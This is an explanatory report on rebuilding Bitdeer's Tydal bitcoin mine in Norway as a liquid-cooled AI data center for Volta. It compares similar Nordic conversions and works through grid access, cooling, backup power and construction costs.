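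Companies use guarantees of origin to document that their electricity is renewable. A renewable producer can get one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and sell it separately from the electricity, including to a buyer in another European country. A German company can therefore buy certificates from a Norwegian hydropower plant and report its consumption as renewable, although it never receives the plant's power. A Norwegian customer without certificates cannot make that claim, even if it is next door to the plant, because doing so could count the same megawatt-hour twice. Norway's official disclosure assigns such customers a European leftover mix that includes coal, gas and nuclear power.

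A power purchase agreement may or may not include the certificates, so it does not settle the question either. Bitdeer's second-quarter results do not identify the seller in the Norwegian contracts or mention guarantees of origin. To back the claim contractually, Bitdeer or Volta would need about 1.17 million certificates a year for the leased halls at full load. Without them, a tenant could not report the power as "100 percent renewable" in its climate accounts, although the phrase fairly describes the surrounding grid.

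Even with the certificates, the data center would not add renewable power. Nea and Tya have been running since the 1960s and would produce about as much without the data center. The electricity Tydal uses would otherwise have gone to other customers in Norway or Sweden, or Statkraft would have saved the water to generate power later.

### The value of already being connected

According to *Datasenternæringen i Norge* (2026), a fact sheet from the Norwegian research institute Fafo, access to power and grid capacity determines where data centers are built. Capacity has become hard to get. In May 2025, according to Stortinget, Statnett was handling requests from new consumers for 28,188 MW, including 9,829 MW for data centers. Statnett had reserved 2,362 MW for data centers and put another 4,210 MW in a queue. The remaining 3,257 MW was for cases it had not finished assessing or did not consider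 mature enough.

The minister's reply lists the data center projects by municipality, with Tydal's 140 MW expansion among the larger reservations:

| Municipality of the grid connection | Reserved (MW) | In the queue (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time | 426 | 150 |
| Modalen | 300 | 300 |
| Narvik | 230 | 0 |
| Tydal | 140 | 0 |
| Ringerike | 139.5 | 521 |
| Stjørdal | 0 | 180 |
| Rana | 0 | 436 |
| Porsanger | 0 | 600 |

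A project in Stjørdal, in the same county as Tydal, had requested 180 MW, the same capacity as the Tydal campus. It was still in the queue when Bitdeer was already powering up its new halls.

The wait for a grid connection depends on which line or substation has to be built first. Statnett's *Reservasjon av kapasitet til 120 MW produksjon under Sautso transformatorstasjon* makes a 120 MW reservation for a power producer in Alta, in the far north, conditional on a new line due in 2032. Up to 90 MW could connect earlier on interruptible terms. A data center waiting for a new line would face the same kind of delay, although it would use power rather than supply it.

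Closer to Tydal, Statnett warned in its *Konsesjonssøknad Klæbu* that new projects around Trondheim might be refused a connection. Tensio had already received inquiries from several power-intensive projects there. Statnett's solution includes two larger transformers at Klæbu. NVE approved the work on July 6, 2026, in *Oppgradering og utvidelse av Klæbu transformatorstasjon*. The case number dates from 2024, so getting permission seems to have taken at least a year and a half, not counting construction.

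By August 2026, Statnett had reserved about 7,700 MW of capacity in the existing and planned grid for new consumption of all kinds, according to the consultancy THEMA's report *Strømforsyningen 2035* (2026). Much of that capacity is on lines that have not been built yet. Data centers compete for it with hydrogen and battery plants, transport, and oil companies that want to electrify their platforms. *Kapasiteten i strømnettet*, a report by Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, lists these competing uses as sources of growing demand.

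A reservation can also be lost. Statnett revoked one held by the battery company Freyr, and RME ruled in December 2025 that Statnett had not broken its duty to give customers access to the market. Freyr appealed. Since July 2026, projects of 100 MW or more have had to meet stricter readiness tests. These tests, set out in Statnett's *Modenhetskrav for forbrukstilknytninger ≥ 100 MW* (2026), also apply to projects that already have a reservation or a place in the queue. In the far north, Statnett has put reservations on hold to keep the grid secure, although customers there keep the roughly 1,150 MW they already have (Statnett, 2026). Such delays can cost a customer money or even end a project, according to *Revisjonsrapport Statnett*, RME's audit of how Statnett handles connections.

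Tydal has already been through this process. Its equipment is in place and has carried the load of a mine, so Bitdeer no longer has to persuade Statnett that the project is real. The site's history gives a rough idea of the time saved. Tydal Data Center AS needed four and a half years from its founding to get power to all its halls, even though its plot was next to a substation. At that pace, a company starting from nothing in August 2026, when Volta signed its lease, would have full power in early 2031. Bitdeer has promised Volta the first half of its capacity by the end of 2026.

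## Other Nordic mining sites that turned to AI

The bitcoin mine at Glomfjord, on the coast of northern Norway, turned to AI before Tydal did. Nscale began renting out AI computing there in 2024, more than a year before Bitdeer named Tydal as an AI site. Glomfjord is the only site below where conversion has clearly gone beyond planning and construction. At Boden in northern Sweden, HIVE Digital Technologies has stopped mining and is negotiating with an AI tenant. Bitzero is expanding its mine at Namsskogan, in the same county as Tydal, for a tenant that hopes to start in 2027. Bitdeer's other Norwegian site, near Molde, was still a mine in the summer of 2026.

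### Glomfjord, from 2024

Glomfjord is an industrial town in Meløy municipality, close to the Arctic Circle. Hydrokraft opened a data center there in 2021, and Arkon Energy bought it in September 2022, according to Data Center Map's *Nscale Glomfjord AI Data Centre*. Arkon supplied power and space for cryptocurrency mining and had other sites in North America and Australia, totaling about 300 MW.

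Nscale grew out of Arkon and launched in May 2024. According to a press account of the split quoted by Lockwood, who keeps notes on GPU rental companies, Arkon had been set up for mining, while Nscale was to meet the soaring demand for AI data centers. Nscale sells computing as an AI cloud, so it could start without first finding one large tenant.

The new business specialized in chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI processors. Datacenter Forum's *Nscale launches sustainable high performance GPU cloud in Norway* described Glomfjord as one of the first cloud services to specialize in AMD chips. Its main GPU was the MI300X, whose unusually large memory lets each chip hold more of an AI model. Coinlive also lists an older AMD GPU and three Nvidia GPUs, including the V100 from 2017.

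An operator can cool these GPUs with air by putting fewer in each rack, while the Vera Rubin racks that Volta will install at Tydal need liquid cooling. Glomfjord has adiabatic cooling, which cools the incoming air by evaporating water into it, and two separate fiber connections. Nscale had to bring in new computers, but it could probably put the first of them in the existing building.

Nscale ordered a new building at Glomfjord for its next generation of GPUs. The existing data center had 30 MW, and InfraPartners was to put up a liquid-cooled 30 MW building next to it from factory-built modules. Data Center Dynamics' *Nscale to expand Glomfjord data center in Norway with 30MW building* gave the second quarter of 2025 as the opening date. Coinlive lists the site at 60 MW, which is the sum of the two buildings and seems to count the second before it was ready. It is unclear whether the second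 building opened on schedule, so 30 MW is the safer figure for what Nscale has converted.

Nscale has not disclosed the cost of the conversion. Its first large financing round, led by Sandton Capital Partners, raised $155 million for growth in Europe and North America. The whole sum would buy about 3,100 GPUs at the price Bitdeer paid for its early Nvidia servers, nearly $50,000 per GPU. With cooling, they would draw perhaps 5 MW, a sixth of what the first building could supply. AMD's chips may have been cheaper, but the money would still have bought far fewer GPUs than the building could power.

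Nscale later raised far more money. In September 2025 it raised another $1.1 billion in a round led by the Norwegian industrial group Aker, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Nvidia and Nokia also invested. Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3 percent stake, which values Nscale at about $3.1 billion. The land was for a new Norwegian data center with OpenAI as the anchor customer, and Nscale had also announced a large project with Microsoft in England. Nscale started at the former mine, but investors put in the largest sums when it had well-known customers and new sites to build on.

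Nscale's web page *Glomfjord, Norway* describes the site as an AI data center that runs entirely on renewable energy. The company has considered using the site's waste heat to warm a local swimming pool.

### Boden, from 2025

Boden is a town in northern Sweden, just south of the Arctic Circle. HIVE, which is listed in Toronto and New York, began renting a 32 MW data center there, known as Big Boden, in 2018. It first used the site to mine Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, with GPUs. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and HIVE's later mining at Boden used bitcoin rigs.

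HIVE's first AI plan for Boden was small. In October 2025 the company said it would upgrade a Tier 1 data center there to Tier 3 and install liquid cooling for 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to W.Media's *HIVE Digital upgrades AI Cloud infrastructure in Sweden*. Tier 1 is the Uptime Institute's lowest grade, for data centers with a single path for power and cooling. HIVE planned to start construction before the end of the year and rent out the GPUs through its own AI cloud. The data center was probably the 7 MW one mentioned in TodayOnChain's *HIVE to phase down bitcoin mining in Sweden*, not Big Boden.

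HIVE's president, Aydin Kilic, told Datacenter Forum that reusing a former mine's infrastructure would bring in cash much sooner than building on an empty plot. Johanna Thörnblad, who heads the company's Swedish business, made a similar argument and pointed to the two years HIVE had already spent running AI computers in Stockholm.

HIVE cut back its bitcoin mining at Boden for a different reason, a dispute with the Swedish authorities over how they applied and enforced tax rules. It complained of "misuse" of the rules and said they had made mining in Sweden opaque and uneconomic, as crypto.news' *HIVE Digital quietly trades hashprice for GPU hours* reported. HIVE is a party to the dispute, so its account is not neutral, but it did act on its complaint and was shutting down its mining in the town by the time Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026) appeared on June 30.

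Much of HIVE's AI expansion went to Canada, where it planned to increase its liquid-cooled capacity from 4 MW to 16.6 MW, enough for about 4,000 GPUs. The tax dispute was a reason for HIVE to stop mining at Boden, but it did not by itself lead to a new use for the site.

HIVE then bought Big Boden from Bodens Utvecklings AB, Boden municipality's development company. The municipal council approved the sale, and HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) announced it on June 18 without giving a price. As with Bitdeer's purchase at Tydal two years earlier, ownership makes it easier to offer a tenant a long lease.

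In the same announcement, HIVE put its investment in the Boden area at more than 960 million kronor (about $100 million) over eight years. That figure includes electricity, which may account for most of it. Running the 32 MW site around the clock for eight years at $44 per megawatt-hour, Bitdeer's recent average, would cost about $99 million. The investment is therefore poor evidence that the building is ready for AI. HIVE planned to start upgrading Big Boden toward Tier 3 only after the purchase closed.

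The company had found a possible tenant by November. Basis Desk's *HIVE Eyes $45M Annual Revenue from Sweden AI Data Center* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto news site Decrypt, describes talks with an unnamed Swedish technology company about a ten-year colocation lease worth about $45 million a year. The tenant would get 25 MW of IT capacity for up to 10,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

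The number of GPUs is realistic. Bitdeer plans to run 9,216 GB300s on 21.7 MW at Johor Bahru, and at that density 25 MW would be enough for about 10,600. The other 7 MW at Big Boden, or 22 percent of the gross capacity, would go to cooling, losses and reserves. At Tydal, Bitdeer expects the corresponding share of the leased halls to be 9 percent. If HIVE could match that, it would have about 29 MW to rent out instead of 25.

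The two companies have not signed anything binding. They still have to agree on terms including the deposit and the conditions for ending the lease early. A lender's consultant has inspected the site, but Kilic told investors that HIVE would borrow for the project only once it had a contract. This protects HIVE from rebuilding the site without a tenant, but it also means that most of the construction is probably still to come.

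The rent should cover the conversion. At Bajarin's $6 million to $13 million per megawatt, a new 25 MW data center would cost $150 million to $325 million, or three to seven years of rent before interest and running costs. HIVE already has the grid connection and a building, so it may pay less. The tenant would presumably buy the GPUs, which at $50,000 each would cost about $500 million, more than the data center.

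HIVE has been quicker to sign AI contracts than to start running them. In November it had AI cloud contracts worth $185 million a year across the company, but only $40 million worth was running. In June it still listed converting its Swedish facilities as a future plan. Thirteen months after announcing the first upgrade at Boden, HIVE had not yet signed a lease for the larger site, although conversion had been promised as a quick route.

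Northern Data, a German company with a background in cryptocurrency mining, also has a data center in Boden. Its AI business is now doing well. Northern Data (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of about €59 million, up from €8 million a year earlier, and raised its forecast for the year, citing better prices and high use of its GPUs. But its cash fell from €40 million to €24 million in three months. These figures cover the whole company and are not evidence that it has converted a mine at Boden.

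### Namsskogan, from 2026

Bitzero's mine at Namsskogan is in the north of Trøndelag, next to the Tunnsjødal hydropower station. The mine dates from 2023, according to Baxtel's *Bitzero*. Unlike Tydal, Namsskogan is in the price area NO4, which covers northern Norway and usually has lower electricity prices.

At the end of 2025 Bitzero was still improving the site as a mine. Oladimeji (2025), in *Kevin O’Leary's Bitzero Signs 10MW PPA in Norway*, reported that the company had signed a contract for 10 MW of power at about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. This would lower the average price for the 40 MW site from about 4 cents to between 3 and 3.5 cents. The upper figure is the weighted average of 10 MW at 2 cents and 30 MW at 4 cents. At full load, a half-cent reduction would save Bitzero about $1.75 million a year, which matters to a miner but is small compared with the rent from an AI tenant.

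On May 5, 2026, the computing infrastructure company OneQode announced that it and Bitzero had signed a binding letter for a 15-year lease of 110 MW (OneQode, 2026). OneQode described the project as its large-scale entry into the European AI market. It plans to install GPUs in stages, with the first ones running in the first half of 2027.

OneQode leased 110 MW at a mine that had 40 MW when it signed, so Bitzero has to add at least 70 MW. Data Center Map lists 110 MW as the first phase of the expansion and 315 MW as the second. The project is as much a new data center beside a mine as a conversion. Bitzero provides a site with a grid connection, a power station next door and network lines nearby.

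Work has started. Rallies' *Bitzero Secures US$2.6 Billion Lease*, a machine-written summary of the company's news from June 2026, mentions foundations for two 60 MW transformers and upgrades to the substation. Together they could supply 120 MW, just enough for the full lease. If one transformer failed, the other could carry little more than half the load, unless Bitzero can also use the transformers that serve the mine. At Tydal, one of the two transformers could carry about three-quarters of the leased load.

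Bitzero values the lease at $2.6 billion and expects to keep 85 percent of the revenue, or about $151 million a year, after operating costs, which leaves about $27 million for those costs. Electricity alone would cost $29 million to $34 million a year for 110 MW at full load, at the prices Bitzero reported in December. Either OneQode will pay for its electricity separately, as Volta will at Tydal, or the forecast is too optimistic. Separate payment is more likely, since it is common in large data center leases.

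Paying for construction is harder. By Bajarin's estimates, 110 MW of AI data center would cost between $660 million and $1.4 billion. Bitzero listed on Nasdaq only in June, and lenders will want to know whether OneQode can keep paying for 15 years. A binding letter commits the two companies, but its value as security for a loan depends on OneQode's finances and the customers it finds for the GPUs.

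Bitzero has also completed engineering studies for a campus of up to 520 MW in Finland, with a first phase of 80 MW. The campus appears to be a new development, not a converted bitcoin-mining site.

### Molde, still mining in 2026

Bitdeer's site near Molde, on Norway's west coast, has 84 MW. Bitdeer's list of sites at the end of July 2026 describes it as online, used for mining and "in early assessment of converting to AI Cloud". The conversion had no contractor, tenant or date. As Bitdeer removes its rigs from Tydal, Molde is becoming the company's last mine in Norway.

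Bitdeer has not explained why it converted Tydal first, but its accounts suggest two reasons for not converting Molde yet. One is that mining still brings in cash. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's own mining earned $168.4 million and cost $91.2 million in electricity and other running expenses. The remaining $77.2 million works out to roughly $350,000 a year for each megawatt in use. If Molde matches that average, it brings in about $29 million a year. Depreciation of the rigs exceeded the $77.2 million, but Bitdeer has already paid for most of those rigs and gains nothing by switching them off. It spent another $150 million on its own rigs that quarter and needs somewhere to run them.

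The other reason is the cost of building an AI cloud. At the power usage effectiveness Bitdeer expects at Tydal, Molde could supply about 76 MW to computers, enough for roughly 32,000 GPUs of the kind planned for Johor Bahru. If Bitdeer rented them all out around the clock at $2.70 an hour each, they would earn about $750 million a year. But at $50,000 each, the GPUs would cost about $1.6 billion, not including the rebuilding. Bitdeer's cash at the end of June would have covered less than a third of the GPUs, and the company already had $1.8 billion in debt.

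Bitdeer could convert part of Molde or look for a colocation tenant with its own GPUs. Its policy is to use colocation for large sites, so a tenant would fit better than the AI cloud it is assessing. As landlord, Bitdeer would still have to pay for the building, and it is already paying for one at Tydal. Keeping Molde as a mine costs little and lets the company wait for a customer.

### Which mines convert

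| Site | Owner | Power | AI customer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord | Nscale | 30 MW, plus 30 MW in a new building | Users of Nscale's cloud | AI cloud running since 2024 |
| Boden, smaller site | HIVE | 7 MW | Users of HIVE's cloud | Upgrade announced in 2025 |
| Big Boden | HIVE | 32 MW gross, 25 MW IT | Unnamed Swedish company | Mining stopped, lease not signed |
| Namsskogan | Bitzero | 40 MW, growing to 110 MW | OneQode | Binding letter, under construction |
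| Molde | Bitdeer | 84 MW | None | Mining, early assessment for AI |

Size does not determine which sites convert to AI. Glomfjord converted, starting with 30 MW, while Molde has 84 MW and still mines bitcoin. Size does affect what an owner can sell. A large AI developer usually wants a hundred megawatts or more in one place, so Tydal and Namsskogan could each attract a single tenant for a long lease. Glomfjord was too small for that in 2024, so Nscale sold computing to many customers instead. Big Boden is in between, large enough for one corporate tenant but too small for a leading AI laboratory's main cluster.

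Distance from users hasn't been much of an obstacle either. Glomfjord is about 1,900 kilometers from London. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a signal could get there and back in roughly 20 milliseconds on a direct route, and perhaps twice that on a real one. People who use a chatbot wouldn't notice the delay, and it matters even less for training. A remote site does need reliable fiber to convert. Glomfjord has it, and the network lines near Namsskogan are one of that site's selling points, but access to fiber doesn't explain why one mine converts before another.

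The old buildings seem to matter less each year, and at most Nordic mines only the grid connection and the land around it are worth keeping. Nscale could start in an existing data center because many GPUs in 2024 still ran on air cooling, but it ordered a new building for the next generation of GPUs. Bitzero is building most of its capacity from scratch, and HIVE has to raise Big Boden by two Uptime Institute grades. Tydal is the exception because its halls already had liquid cooling.

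Financing explains other differences between the sites. Glomfjord's owner had investors who would pay for GPUs before it had any large customer. HIVE won't borrow until its tenant signs, and Bitdeer would need more than three times its cash to fill Molde with GPUs. Volta's reported $4.7 billion lease at Tydal averages about $2.2 million a year per megawatt of gross capacity. On the same basis, reported rents would average about $1.4 million at Big Boden and, if Namsskogan's 110 MW is gross capacity, about $1.6 million there. These averages are a rough guide, because the leases differ in length and may not include the same services. But a lower rent takes longer to repay the same construction cost, which leaves HIVE and Bitzero less room for cost overruns than Bitdeer has.

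The decision to convert also depends on what else the owner could do with the site. HIVE had stopped mining at Boden because of taxes, so the site would have sat idle without an AI tenant. Bitdeer can keep mining at Molde, where the mine still covers its running costs. If the price of bitcoin fell far enough, or Norwegian power became much more expensive, Bitdeer would have a stronger reason to convert Molde but less cash coming in to pay for it.

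## Rebuilding Tydal for Vera Rubin, from March 2026

On March 30, 2026, Tydal Data Center AS hired Data Center Installations AS (DCI) to convert its bitcoin mine into an AI data center. DCI is a Norwegian contractor that works only on data centers and other critical infrastructure. Since 2025 it has belonged to Sparc Group, a Swedish group of installation companies with more than 1,000 employees. Bitdeer (2026) gave no price for the contract but said DCI would design and build the conversion of all 180 MW, with completion expected in December 2026.

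The halls follow Nvidia's reference design, a set of plans for the power, cooling and layout of a data center that houses Nvidia racks. This let Bitdeer begin work four months before Volta signed the lease. On the call in May, Bitdeer's strategy chief, Basit, said almost the entire design was finished and the likely tenant's requirements were very close to Nvidia's. Tenants differ mainly in how many GB300 and Vera Rubin racks they want, and the design allows for both.

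Bitdeer has kept the December date for only 37 percent of the site. In March the date applied to all 180 MW, and by May only to a first phase. At the end of July, Bitdeer listed half of the leased capacity for the fourth quarter of 2026, the other half for the first quarter of 2027, and the two unleased halls for the second half of 2027. Part of the change may suit Volta, which also needs time to install its racks.

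### Clearing the halls

Bitdeer was removing mining rigs by its May call. During the summer, Haakon Bryhni, who chairs Tydal Data Center, told the newspaper Adresseavisen that the company had thrown out its mining computers and begun rebuilding, according to Digi.no. Some of the halls had been used for mining for less than a year.

In August, Bitdeer's chief financial officer, Michael Potter, told investors that the company's model had the advantage of letting a site keep mining until its AI data center was ready. That works at Rockdale, where the AI buildings will stand on adjacent land. At Tydal the new equipment goes into the old halls, so mining had to stop first. In the second quarter, Bitdeer's mines earned roughly $350,000 per megawatt, annualized, after running costs. At that rate, half a year without mining at 180 MW would cost about $30 million. The actual loss is smaller if Bitdeer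 moved the newer rigs to other sites.

Bitdeer also recorded a net loss of $17.2 million on disposal of property in the second quarter. It did not say which sites the loss came from. Tydal may be one of them, but the company had also removed its mine at Wenatchee.

### Power distribution and backup

Electricity can reach the halls much as it did before, through transformers that reduce it to 415 volts. Data centers in Europe commonly supply AI racks at that voltage, so Bitdeer may be able to keep many of the transformers, though it is unclear whether it has.

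The wiring inside the halls has to deliver far more power to each rack, though each hall's total power need not change much. A Vera Rubin rack draws roughly 200 kilowatts, while a typical mining rack draws about 10. At 415 volts, that is about 280 amperes in each of the three phases, compared with 14 for the mining rack. Operators usually carry a current as large as 280 amperes on heavy metal rails above the racks.

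Backup power is the largest addition to the electrical system. Viseth (2026), in *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt*, reported in November that the site was getting the largest battery in the Nordic countries, meant to carry the data center's full 180 MW. Bryhni calls this a "breathing data center" (translated from Norwegian). When the grid is under strain, the site can draw less from it and run on the battery.

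This matters at Tydal because the grid agreement in the 2025 license lets Tensio cut off 80 of the 180 MW. How well the battery covers that risk depends on how much energy it stores, which is separate from its power. A battery that could run the whole site for one hour would hold 180 MWh. If Tensio cut the supply to the firm 100 MW and Bitdeer switched off the two unleased halls, Volta's halls would be 33 MW short at full load, and that battery could fill the gap for about five and a half hours. A battery that could run the whole site for only 15 minutes would fill the gap for less than an hour and a half. Longer interruptions would need generators, which Basit said in February were still to be added.

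Viseth also describes a high-voltage capacitor bank to even out the GPUs' power use. The GPUs in a training run pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand can rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds, which disturbs the voltage for other customers on the grid. A conventional capacitor bank mainly keeps the voltage steady. Smoothing the swings in actual power requires a device that stores more energy and responds very quickly, so the large battery will probably do part of the smoothing.

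### From the chip to the lake

In a Vera Rubin rack, a metal cold plate sits against each processor, and coolant flows through narrow channels inside the plate. The coolant is usually water with an additive that prevents corrosion and freezing.

The amount of coolant follows from a simple relation:

heat removed = flow × heat capacity of the coolant × rise in temperature

Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per liter for each degree Celsius it warms. If the cooling water warms by 10°C passing through a 200-kilowatt rack, the rack needs 200 ÷ (4.2 × 10), or about 4.8 liters a second, enough to fill a bathtub in roughly half a minute.

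The warm coolant runs to a distribution unit with pumps and a heat exchanger. In the exchanger, it passes along one side of a stack of thin metal plates, while water from the building's cooling system passes along the other. Heat crosses the plates but the liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the cold plates. The cooled liquid then returns to the rack.

The building's water must release its heat outdoors, through dry coolers (large radiators with fans) or a second heat exchanger cooled by lake water. Where neither cools the water enough, the operator needs chillers, refrigeration machines whose compressors use a lot of electricity.

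The newer mining halls already had a version of this system, which piped water to the rigs' chips. A hall will use about as much power as before and give off about as much heat, so Bitdeer may be able to reuse some of the outdoor coolers and main pipes. But it has to deliver coolant to fewer, much hotter racks, and it can no longer tolerate a stopped pump. If 100 liters of coolant stood still in a 200-kilowatt rack, they would warm by about half a degree every second, so the pumps need backup power just as the computers do.

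### How much the cold helps

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin could run on cooling water at 45°C and that data centers would not need chillers. The outside air must be cooler than 45°C because each heat exchange between the rack and the air requires a temperature difference. If the building's water has to be 4 degrees cooler than the rack's coolant, and a dry cooler can bring that water to within 8 degrees of the outside air, the system works as long as the air is no warmer than about 33°C.

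Tydal meets that condition almost all the time. Winter temperatures in inland Trøndelag are usually below freezing, and summer afternoons seldom get much above 25°C, although a heat wave can push them past 30°C. The lake adds further margin. Water is densest at 4°C, so the depths of a lake that freezes in winter usually stay cold well into summer, even as the surface warms.

Bitdeer credits both the climate and the lake for its expected power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.1, but the climate probably matters more. At full load the leased halls give off 133 MW of heat. Removing all of it with lake water that warms by 10°C would take about 3.2 cubic meters a second. That is about an eighth of the average flow through the Nea hydropower plant, which is about 25 cubic meters a second judging by its annual production and 375-meter drop. Moving that much water would require a sizable waterworks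 in a river system that Statkraft already regulates. Basit did not name the lake or say how much water the site would draw. Bitdeer may intend to use the lake only on the hottest days or for part of the equipment.

A PUE of 1.1 allows 10 kilowatts of overhead for every 100 kilowatts of computing. Losses in transformers and backup equipment might take about half of that, with pumps, fans and lighting taking the rest. A chiller typically moves about five units of heat for each unit of electricity, so running one around the clock would add about 20 kilowatts and raise the PUE to 1.3. Running it for only 5 percent of the year would add 0.01 to the annual average.

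The lease also provides too little power for full-time chillers. Volta's halls have 133 MW for 121 MW of computers, a margin of 12 MW. Chillers for the whole load would alone need about twice that. The design works only if outside air and the lake can do almost all the cooling, even on the warmest day of the year.

A PUE of 1.1 is believable in Tydal's climate, but it is a design figure, and in October Evertiq described it as the company's goal. Measuring PUE takes a year of operation because it varies between summer and winter. The first year's figure may be worse than later ones, since pumps and transformers use some power however few computers are running. Even if Bitdeer meets its dates, a full year of data for all four leased halls will not be available before the spring of 2028.

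Warm coolant reduces the advantage of Tydal's cold climate. By the same calculation, a data center in London or Frankfurt could cool Vera Rubin without chillers nearly every day of the year. Cold air still allows smaller coolers and slower fans, and a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of the power. It also means that rooms with batteries and other air-cooled equipment, which cannot withstand 45°C, rarely need refrigeration.

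Suppose a well-designed site in a warmer country reached a PUE of 1.15. With the same 133 MW of gross capacity, it could supply about 116 MW of computers, 5 MW less than Tydal. Bitdeer expects $2.4 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity, so the difference is worth about $13 million a year to the landlord. Running 121 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.15 would also save about $2 million a year in electricity at Bitdeer's recent average price, and that saving goes to Volta, which pays for the power. Both sums are small beside a rent of nearly $300 million a year. The cheap power and the existing grid connection are much stronger reasons to build at Tydal than the weather.

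### Immersion cooling and greenhouses

After DCI got the contract, BingX's *Bitdeer’s Tydal site to be rebuilt* reported that the AI data center would use immersion cooling. This is almost certainly wrong. Bitdeer did not mention immersion when it announced the contract. It said the halls would follow Nvidia's reference design, and Nvidia builds Vera Rubin for cold plates.

The claim probably comes from Bitdeer's abandoned plan to use immersion cooling in the mining halls. BingX also mentioned hydropower, which was not in the announcement either, so it may have mixed the news with an older description of the site.

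The report of heat reuse has better evidence behind it. Bitdeer said in March that it planned to use excess heat to produce food on a neighboring property. By November, according to Viseth, Tydal Data Center had built a road to a nearby municipal plot and laid district heating pipes, fiber and conduits for electricity, although Norway does not require the company to use the heat. Nobody has built a greenhouse there yet. Bryhni told Viseth that he dreams of growing tomatoes, cucumbers and perhaps mangoes. He also has ideas for farming Arctic char on land and turning wood chips into charcoal.

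Water that leaves the racks at around 50°C can heat a greenhouse directly, while the lukewarm air from an ordinary mine would need a heat pump to be of much use. Growers also burn propane to get carbon dioxide, which makes plants grow faster. Bryhni says that burning propane will be illegal from 2031 and that growers are looking for alternatives. The data center can replace the heat from propane but not the carbon dioxide, so he suggests getting some of that from the fish farm, whose water would also carry nutrients for the plants.

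Even a successful greenhouse would use little of the heat. Single glass loses about 6 watts per square meter per degree of difference between inside and outside, so a hectare kept at 20°C would need about 2.4 MW on a night of −20°C. Using all the heat from Volta's computers on such a night would take about 50 hectares of greenhouses, and much more in summer. The data center's whole plot covers 11.5 hectares, according to Evertiq. Bitdeer therefore has to build enough cooling for the full load with or without a greenhouse, and heat reuse will not noticeably reduce the construction cost.

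### Fiber, testing and handover

Tydal also needed new network connections for AI. Bryhni told Digi.no in August that the company had leased dark fiber in many directions. Dark fiber is cable already in the ground that customers light with their own equipment, so they can add capacity without asking a telecom company. Several Norwegian fiber suppliers have equipment in the data center. Viseth mentions new fiber among the construction work in November.

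Bryhni said the American AI company would serve customers in Europe, including many in Norway. That suggests the site would run at least some inference. Because users would be waiting for answers, the site would need more than one network route out of the valley, so that a single broken cable would not stop the service.

The network between the racks comes later, with Volta's computers. Bitdeer's part is to deliver halls in which they can run.

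Before that, the contractor has to show that the systems work together. DCI's services include testing and commissioning, which in a data center usually starts with single components and ends with the whole building. Technicians flush the coolant pipes to remove particles that could block the cold plates. They connect load banks, which are large heaters that use as much power as the computers will, and check whether the cooling keeps up. Then they cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries take over. Faults often show up only in this last stage, when there is little time to order new parts.

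By May, technical advisers had begun examining the project for the future tenant. When Volta accepts a phase as ready for service, it can start using the capacity. It may still need weeks to install and test its racks, so a hall may not do any useful AI work until weeks after Bitdeer hands it over.

The AI data center will need more workers than the bitcoin mine did. Tydal Data Center had about 50 employees in August and expected around 100 jobs at the site, including customers' specialists. The municipality has 770 people and is short of housing, so the company was having 15 houses built, nine of which were finished.

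### Is the conversion cheap?

In August, Bitdeer put the remaining construction cost at about $500 million, which it called much more efficient than building on an empty plot. It planned to borrow the money against the project. The remaining cost is about $4.1 million for each of the 121 MW of IT capacity that Volta is leasing. Bajarin's estimates for new liquid-cooled AI data centers are $6 million to $8 million per megawatt, or $10 million to $13 million with full redundancy. Tydal appears to cost between a third and two-thirds as much.

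But the $500 million is only what Bitdeer still had to pay in August, while Bajarin's figures cover a whole project. A fair comparison has to include what Bitdeer had already spent on Tydal, which it has not published, though its accounts allow a rough estimate. In the second quarter, the first after it hired DCI, Bitdeer spent $116 million across all its sites on data center construction, GPUs, and tariffs and freight for mining rigs. If all of that had gone to Tydal, adding it and the roughly $23 million that the company budgeted for the mining halls and their electrical equipment would bring the total to about $640 million, or $5.3 million per megawatt, which would still be cheap compared with Bajarin's figures.

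Bryhni's account suggests a higher figure. He would not tell Digi.no how much had been spent on the data center, but he said it was many billions of kroner. If three billion kroner (about $310 million) had been spent before August, the total would be about $810 million, or $6.7 million per megawatt, well within Bajarin's range for a new liquid-cooled site. Bryhni may have been counting equipment the company had ordered but not yet paid for, in which case the $500 million includes some of the same money.

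The cost per megawatt could also be lower, because Basit spoke of the remaining capital needs of Tydal as a whole, which could include the two halls that Volta has not leased. All six halls could supply about 164 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.1, and $500 million spread over that capacity is about $3 million per megawatt.

Tydal is probably cheaper than a new site with the same equipment, because Bitdeer already had the land, the halls, the grid connection and some of the cooling. The saving is likely to be smaller than the $4.1 million figure implies, and how much smaller depends on the backup power. If the battery replaces most of the generators that Bajarin's more expensive data centers have, part of the apparent saving comes from that difference in backup power rather than from reusing the site.

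None of these figures includes the computers, which Volta pays for. Bryhni told Viseth that this investment was about ten times the value of Bitdeer's contract, or 500 billion kroner (about $52 billion). That cannot be right for Tydal alone. At the density Bitdeer plans for Johor Bahru, 121 MW would run about 51,000 GPUs, so each would have to cost about a million dollars. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $2.6 billion. Vera Rubin GPUs may well cost more than $50,000, but not twenty times as much. A total of about $5 billion, ten times the remaining construction cost, would be closer, and it matches the financing that Volta had secured by August, according to Bloomberg.

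### Progress toward the two dates

Bitdeer has promised Volta the first half of the leased capacity by December 31, 2026, and the second half by March 31, 2027. Potter told investors in August that there was "significant work ahead" before the first deadline. Evertiq found extensive construction under way in October.

The most recent account is Viseth's, from November 20. Bryhni compared the site to an anthill, with several hundred people at work. Viseth called the schedule very tight and reported that operations were to start at New Year.

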